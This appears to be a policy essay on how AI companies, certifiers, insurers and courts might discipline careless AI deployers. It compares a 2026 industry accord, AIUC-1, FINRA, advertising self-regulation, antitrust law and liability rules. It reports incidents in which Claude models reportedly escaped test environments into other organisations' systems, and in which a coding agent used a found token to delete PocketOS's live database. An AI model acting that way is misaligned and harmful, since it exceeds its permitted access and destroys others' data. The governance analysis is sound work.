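Even with these powers, FINRA has not kept dishonest brokers out of the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records to study financial advisers in the United States, and found that 7% had a record of misconduct and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. Misconduct might be more common without FINRA, but the study could not test this because it had no unregulated advisers for comparison. It does show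 that publishing records of misconduct is not enough if some employers are willing to overlook them.

### Objections to the standards body

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but objects to a few large companies setting them and deciding who may take part. His own company could be shut out.

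Testing could put small developers at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. If a set of tests costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue, while one with $200 million pays 10%. The body could charge companies by size, as FINRA does, or test only the most powerful systems, as Hassabis suggested. Both are good answers to the complaint about cost but not to the complaint about control, because the companies in the talks would presumably set the fees and choose which systems count as powerful.

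Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against a shared standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). About two weeks later, Zuckerberg signed the White House accord and told reporters it was "a start." The two positions are consistent if he prefers each company to hire its own auditor rather than answer to a body that its rivals helped design. But a standards body without Meta would face the free-riding problem from the beginning, because Meta could benefit from any public trust the others earned while releasing its own models without waiting for the tests.

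Other critics doubt the companies would keep their word. Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules instead of voluntary ones, eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people become very frightened when they suspect some companies will not "do the right thing." He considers accidents unavoidable and wants the industry to report them openly and learn from them quickly.

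The companies' recent behaviour gives some support to Altman's answer. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents during testing, according to Mascellino. But nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents they have not disclosed. Minor accidents are also the easiest to report openly, so these disclosures don't show whether a company would be as open about one that could cost it billions in damages.

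A more practical reply is that voluntary rules may be the only national ones available for now. Trump opposes new federal legislation, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. The accord says its measures might eventually become law. If companies use the next year to find out which tests work, legislators could write a better law. But legislators might also decide the problem is solved and write none, which is the danger Andrew King saw in Responsible Care.

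### Who is left out

Six companies signed the accord, and the proposed standards body would test only the most powerful models. Deployers are far more numerous. The United States has about six million businesses with employees. If only 1% of them gave an agent the power to change records or spend money, there would be 60,000 American deployers.

The PocketOS case illustrates how much the accord leaves out. Anthropic has since promised to prevent its models from entering systems in unintended ways, which might cover an agent that finds a token and uses it to delete a database. Cursor, PocketOS and Railway have promised nothing under the accord. Nobody has to check which tokens a small company leaves on its computers, or whether its hosting company delays deletions.

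The agreements could still help people who deal with careless deployers, because so many agents run on the same few models. If an audit leads one developer to make its model get confirmation before deleting data, thousands of deployers could have a safer agent without doing anything themselves. Industry clubs in chemicals and oil could not have improved safety at so many companies through so few members.

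But a developer cannot fix every mistake remotely. A model may be unable to distinguish a live database from a test copy, especially if the deployer has labelled them badly. Many deployers also want agents that work without interruption, and they can switch off requests for approval. The 2023 commitments had the same gap, and Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones address the long supply chains through which AI reaches its users.

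### Certificates for AI agents

The best-known certificate for agents is AIUC-1, which the start-up AIUC released in 2025. Its standard covers areas such as security, privacy, reliability and harmful behaviour. An outside auditor checks the company's procedures, and testers try to make the agent fail. The certificate lasts a year, and testing continues throughout. The testing makes certification more demanding than a paperwork check, and it matters because an agent can behave badly even when its owner has a good written policy.

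According to Deutscher, AIUC developed the standard with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives at Fortune 500 companies. This suggests large customers are interested, but contributing to a standard doesn't mean a company meets it. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices and agents to other businesses, was one of the first companies to be certified. There seems to be no public figure for how many ordinary deployers are certified.

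Vendors such as ElevenLabs have a reason to apply for certification, because a bank buying an agent can ask several vendors for a certificate and reject those without one. Ford and General Motors did much the same when they told suppliers to get ISO 14001 certification. The car-rental businesses that used PocketOS were much less likely to ask how it managed its coding agent. A small deployer would therefore pay for an audit that few of its customers would notice.

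A vendor's certificate also does not cover risks in the customer's own setup. If Cursor had held one, testers might have checked whether its agent stopped before a destructive command, but they would not have searched PocketOS's computers for a powerful token. Buyers could easily assume that a certified agent is safe however they set it up, which might make some deployers less careful.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is closer to a certificate for deployers, because any organisation that develops or uses AI can apply. Like ISO 14001, it requires a system for managing risks but sets no maximum number of incidents. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have certificates, but these are again large suppliers that already had staff who could handle an audit.

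Staufer and colleagues found little public evidence of outside testing, even for well-known agents, though some of the companies may have become certified since. Nobody has yet studied whether certified agents cause less damage. Certified companies probably differ from others in size, customers and the tasks they give their agents, so a simple comparison of incidents would have the same problem as the raw figures for Responsible Care.

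### What advertising does differently

Advertising has a form of self-regulation that reaches companies whether or not they join. In the United States, a company that thinks a competitor's advertisement is misleading can complain to the National Advertising Division, part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. The Division asks the advertiser for evidence and publishes a summary of its decision. It cannot impose a fine, but if an advertiser refuses to take part or ignores the decision, it can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission, which has legal powers against deceptive advertising.

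The system already covers claims about AI. In April 2025 the Division recommended that Apple change or drop its claim that certain Apple Intelligence features were "available now," because some were not. The Division could also examine a deployer's claim that a person approves every refund or that its agent cannot access customers' bank details. Such checks would be useful because a promise of human oversight reassures people even when it is false.

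Britain's Advertising Standards Authority uses software to search for misleading advertisements without waiting for complaints, and in 2024 it had about 34,000 changed or withdrawn. A small levy on advertising spending pays for its work, so companies contribute without having to volunteer.

Both systems depend on advertisements being public. A competitor can see a false claim and has a commercial reason to report it. But it cannot see that a deployer has given an agent too much access, and once the agent has deleted something, a report comes too late to prevent the loss. Advertising rules could stop deployers from lying about their precautions, but they could not require deployers to take any, and a deployer that made no safety claims would have nothing to defend.

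### How the arrangements compare

The table applies four of the features from the earlier comparison of industry programmes. FINRA and advertising appear as models from other industries.

| Arrangement | Who is covered | Outside audit | Penalties | Published results | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers | None announced | None announced | No results for each member | No |
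| 2023 commitments | 16 AI companies | Testing of models, not of compliance | None | Companies' own reports | No |
| 2026 accord | Five developers and a chipmaker | Yes, but no date for finishing | None announced | No duty to publish | A task force with no announced penalties |
| Proposed AI standards body | Developers of the most powerful models | Tests before release | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
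| AIUC-1 | Companies that apply, mostly vendors | Yes | Loss of certificate | Certificates, not incident rates | No |
| FINRA | Nearly all US brokers serving the public | Its own inspectors | Fines, suspensions and bans | Disciplinary records | SEC |
| US advertising self-regulation | National advertisers, whether or not they join | Review of disputed claims | Referral to a regulator | Summaries of decisions | Federal Trade Commission |

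The accord is a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it requires an outsider to check the controls. A company could make it much stronger with little effort by publishing its auditor's name, what the auditor could access and a summary of the findings, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. If one of the six did this, customers could ask the other five why they had not.

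AIUC-1 comes closest to checking how an agent behaves in use, and a vendor that fails can lose sales. But the companies that most need checking are the least likely to apply. FINRA and the advertising bodies reach reluctant companies because a government agency can act against those that refuse to cooperate. No comparable arrangement requires an ordinary business to show anyone what its AI agents can access.

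## How could an industry body discipline careless deployers?

An industry body has little power of its own over careless deployers. Most of them would not be members, and antitrust law restricts how far competitors may punish one another. Model suppliers, insurers and courts can reach more companies, but they first have to find out which company was careless.

### Fines and expulsion

Suppose an industry body learns that one member lets its agents delete customers' data without approval. It could fine the member, expel it, or ask everyone else to stop dealing with it. Fines and expulsion don't affect companies that never joined. Among members, a fine works only if the company would rather pay than leave, and expulsion works only if membership is valuable.

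An industry body that tries to be tougher soon faces limits under antitrust law, which forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. In the 1930s, American dress designers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild to stop manufacturers from copying their work. Members refused to supply shops that sold copies, and the Guild inspected members' accounts and fined those that broke the boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal and would have been illegal even if the copying was against the law. The judges called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" with its own trials and punishments.

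Expelling a member isn't always illegal. In 1985 the US Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of an office-supply shop as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that shops needed the cooperative to compete. A club of AI deployers is therefore safest legally when expulsion does little harm to a company, but few companies will fear expulsion in that case.

Courts have reason to be suspicious of industry safety rules, because companies have used safety as a pretext for shutting out competitors. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic pipes out of its code. Large AI companies could similarly write a safety rule that only their own products meet.

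### The dispute over slowing down

A lawsuit may soon show how American courts treat cooperation between AI companies. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They say the companies did this largely on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and the leaders of the other three responded in agreement.

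Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and, in the essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company deciding to do so by itself. An agreement to slow down limits what customers can buy, but an agreement to restrict agents' access to live databases mostly does not, so deployers could probably still agree on safety standards even if the plaintiffs won. But the suit came only six days after the essay, and a cautious lawyer might now advise against any agreement with competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate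 AI Safety Risks*, argues that even unfounded fear of antitrust action can deter safety work.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but would welcome guidance from the authorities. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan they describe. One expert warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another doubted that the law lets officials weigh safety against competition, because a Supreme Court decision arguably rules it out. This informal panel was asked about slowing down, not about punishing careless companies.

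Guidance could take a while. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) last issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Trump administration has been unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. The administration described the request for an exemption as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

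Senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill that would protect joint work on AI security, in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. But the companies may not need a new law for most of what they want to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

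The least risky plan for an industry body is probably to write a standard, publish the names of companies that meet it, and let each customer and insurer decide separately how to treat companies that don't.

### Cutting off the model

A model developer can punish a careless deployer by closing its account, even if the deployer belongs to no industry body. Most chemical makers had no supplier with such power over them, whereas nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on models from three companies. A single company can generally choose its own customers, so antitrust law is much less of an obstacle to a developer acting alone than to an industry body.

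Developers have cut off companies that use their models. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the start-up Delphi for building a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, which broke OpenAI's rules on campaigning and impersonation. But nobody had accused the coding company Windsurf of carelessness when, in June 2025, Anthropic cut most of its direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. A developer that supplies companies it also competes with could easily present a commercial decision as a safety measure.

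Suppliers also know too little to identify careless deployers in advance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while the companies that adapt a model for a particular job are often smaller and less technically capable.

The developer's customer may also be the wrong company to punish. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor. If Anthropic had cut off Cursor, it would have punished every business that used Cursor's agent, including those that had set it up carefully. Cursor was in a better position to cut off PocketOS, but PocketOS had already lost its database, so a ban would have given it little more reason to be careful.

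Competition for customers further weakens the threat of a ban. A developer that bans a deployer loses the deployer's fees, perhaps to a less strict rival. If the deployer can move to another model in a week, the ban sets it back only about a week. It can also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so the developer can't cut off access by closing an account.

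The three main developers could make bans more serious by agreeing to refuse one another's banned customers. That would closely resemble the dress designers' boycott, and smaller deployers would have a strong case that they could not compete without access to any of the three. A developer acting alone could instead make its agents ask before every deletion, and let deployers switch this off only after passing an outside check. Deployers would then have a reason to get checked before anything went wrong, although some would choose a less demanding supplier.

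### Could an insurer act as the regulator?

Insurers can make carelessness expensive, but they can also encourage it, because a company that knows its insurer will pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) asks when insurers reduce accidents enough to outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect customers, charge careless ones more and refuse claims from those that broke the policy's conditions. They also sometimes pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

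An insurer's discount for careful customers depends on which losses the policy covers. In the earlier example of twenty deployers, precautions cost 5 a year and cut the yearly chance of an incident from 10% to 2%. The table assumes premiums exactly cover average claims.

| Losses the policy covers | Claims after an incident | Premium without precautions | Premium with precautions | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
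| The deployer's own | 30 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Its own and other deployers' | 100 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| All of these and harm to outsiders | 200 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

An insurer that covers only the deployer's own losses cannot justify a discount of 5, so the deployer still skips precautions. An insurer that covered all twenty deployers for the losses they cause one another could offer a discount of 8. It would also have to check that each deployer had taken the precautions, and if checking cost more than 3 a year per deployer, the scheme would cost more than it saved.

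Trout recommends a similar arrangement for the largest AI developers, in which a single specialised insurer would cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. A company that part-owns its competitors' insurer loses money when they have a disaster, so it has a reason to support strict inspections. US nuclear operators already own an insurer together, though INPO does the inspecting. A single insurer also has no need to undercharge to win customers from a rival. Trout doubts that AI companies would set up such a body without a law requiring them to buy the insurance.

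Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which created the AIUC-1 certificate. He says the company did not fund his research, but it would probably benefit if more AI companies had to buy insurance.

His argument also gives little support for using insurance to discipline ordinary deployers. He expects insurers to do the most good with catastrophes, and much less with small accidents and faulty products, because customers already punish companies for those. A deleted database at a small software company is closer to a small accident than to a catastrophe. He considers a broad, shallow insurance requirement worse than a narrow one for a few developers.

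In their 2022 article *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical about insurers as regulators in general. In Trout's summary of the sceptics' examples, insurers have often failed to prevent moral hazard or to coordinate with one another, and have underpriced risks to gain market share. Some have encouraged customers to protect themselves from lawsuits by ticking boxes or hiding information.

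Cyber insurance is probably the closest comparison, because it covers companies of every size against failures in software that they only partly understand. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff used it in 2025 to argue that liability and insurance have limited power to make AI safe. In an earlier study with Daniel Woods, they interviewed people who deal with data breaches and found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, in case the report ends up in court. Insurers then have less information about which precautions work. A deployer whose agent destroyed a customer's records would have the same reason to avoid a written record.

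Cyber insurance has had some success. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, in which users must give a second proof of identity besides a password. But insurers acted well after the attacks had become common, and AI agents change faster than login systems do.

Agents that run on the same model can also fail at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 claim. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year. If one faulty update to a widely used model leads to such a claim from a fifth of the deployers, the insurer owes $200 million within days. An insurer may respond to this risk by excluding AI agents from all coverage.

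### Making companies pay for the harm

Liability can apply to any deployer that causes harm, whether or not it has joined a club or bought insurance. It also makes the company at fault pay for harm to outsiders, which a club has no financial reason to consider. The law has to hold a company responsible because punishing the agent would not be useful. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on AI agents, which act very fast and make decisions that are hard to interpret.

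Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would therefore fail in a Californian court.

The law doesn't make companies liable for everything their agents do. A victim may have to prove that the company was careless, and the company can blame someone else involved or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Reed and colleagues, who write mainly about British and European law, note that responsibility for a tool's failure normally depends on what its user could have foreseen. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks many AI errors may be unforeseeable unless people can see how the system reaches its decisions.

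That defence should weaken as incidents become public. After the PocketOS case, a business that gives a coding agent the power to delete its live database will find it hard to claim that the danger was unimaginable. Publicity about one deployer's failure could make other deployers more careful by raising their legal risk, even if no customer thinks worse of them.

Software contracts often limit damages to roughly what the customer has paid, so a car-rental business that loses a week's bookings may recover only a few months' software fees. A small deployer also cannot pay more than it owns. If it has $1 million, it has no more financial reason to prevent its agent from causing a $50 million disaster than one costing $1 million.

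*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Benjamin Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes making the other leading AI firms pay what the firm at fault cannot. If one of five developers caused a $30 billion disaster and could pay only $10 billion, the other four would owe $5 billion each. US nuclear operators have a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act. If an accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance covers, every operator may have to contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors.

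Sharing the unpaid bill would give developers a strong reason to watch one another. But the careless developer would not pay any more, so sharing works only if the others can make it change. They would need access to its systems and some way to punish it, and antitrust law might restrict the punishment. Each of the four other developers would also bear only a quarter of the unpaid bill and might leave the monitoring to the other three.

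There are too many ordinary deployers for shared liability to make them monitor one another. If 60,000 American deployers split the $49 million that the small company could not pay, each would owe about $817, which is too little to persuade anyone to inspect a stranger's access settings.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

When an agent causes damage, courts and insurers need to know whose agent it was. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose linking an agent, or each of its actions, to a person or company that can be held accountable for it, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The agent could also carry an ID with certificates listing, for example, the tools it may use. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it for a court case.

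A bank can already trace an agent that uses a customer's account, because it knows which customer has logged in. But many websites have only a username, and Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for agents that deal directly with other agents. People can also strip identifying labels from data. Agent IDs are useful only if the businesses that agents deal with recognise them, so the first companies to adopt them would benefit little.

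Tracing also fails if an owner can easily abandon a bad name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either keep earning honestly or cheat its customers once and start again under a new identity. In simplified form, it stays honest if

gain from cheating < income lost while rebuilding + cost of a new identity + deposit

An agent forfeits its deposit if it cheats. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 a month and holds $8,000 of its customers' money. A new identity would cost $100 and take three months to start earning.

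| | Cost of cheating | Gain from cheating | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months to rebuild, no deposit | $3,100 | $8,000 | Cheat |
| A year to rebuild, no deposit | $12,100 | $8,000 | Stay honest |
| Three months to rebuild, $6,000 deposit | $9,100 | $8,000 | Stay honest |

A good reputation can make cheating more tempting, because customers trust the agent with more money. A deposit helps, but Gatta and colleagues point out that a larger deposit also makes honest work more expensive.

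New identities are already very cheap in some markets. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that owners had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. It cites a study of three such markets by Xiong and colleagues, in which 59 to 91% of reviewers showed signs of taking part in coordinated campaigns. The study looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, which suggests a common owner but does not prove one. A single top rating could lift the typical rated agent's score above 90, and cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents to submit.

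A small company can sometimes shed its name, though FedEx could not. American trucking firms that regulators have shut down for safety violations sometimes reopen under new names. In 2012 the GAO found that 18% of new trucking firms with signs of such a past had severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new firms. A careless deployer could also reopen under a new name unless its ID named the people who ran the company as well as the company itself.

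If customers could trace every database deleted by an agent to the company that gave the agent access, careful deployers would lose less business over other companies' failures. They would also have less reason to pay for an industry club to protect their shared reputation. This would be good for safety if customers and courts then made the careless company bear the loss.

Keeping owners' names private would weaken this effect. A court could still find the right company, but a customer reading about an anonymous agent would have no reason to trust one company's agents more than another's. A record that named only the owner could also mislead people when the model was at fault, so an accurate record would have to name both.
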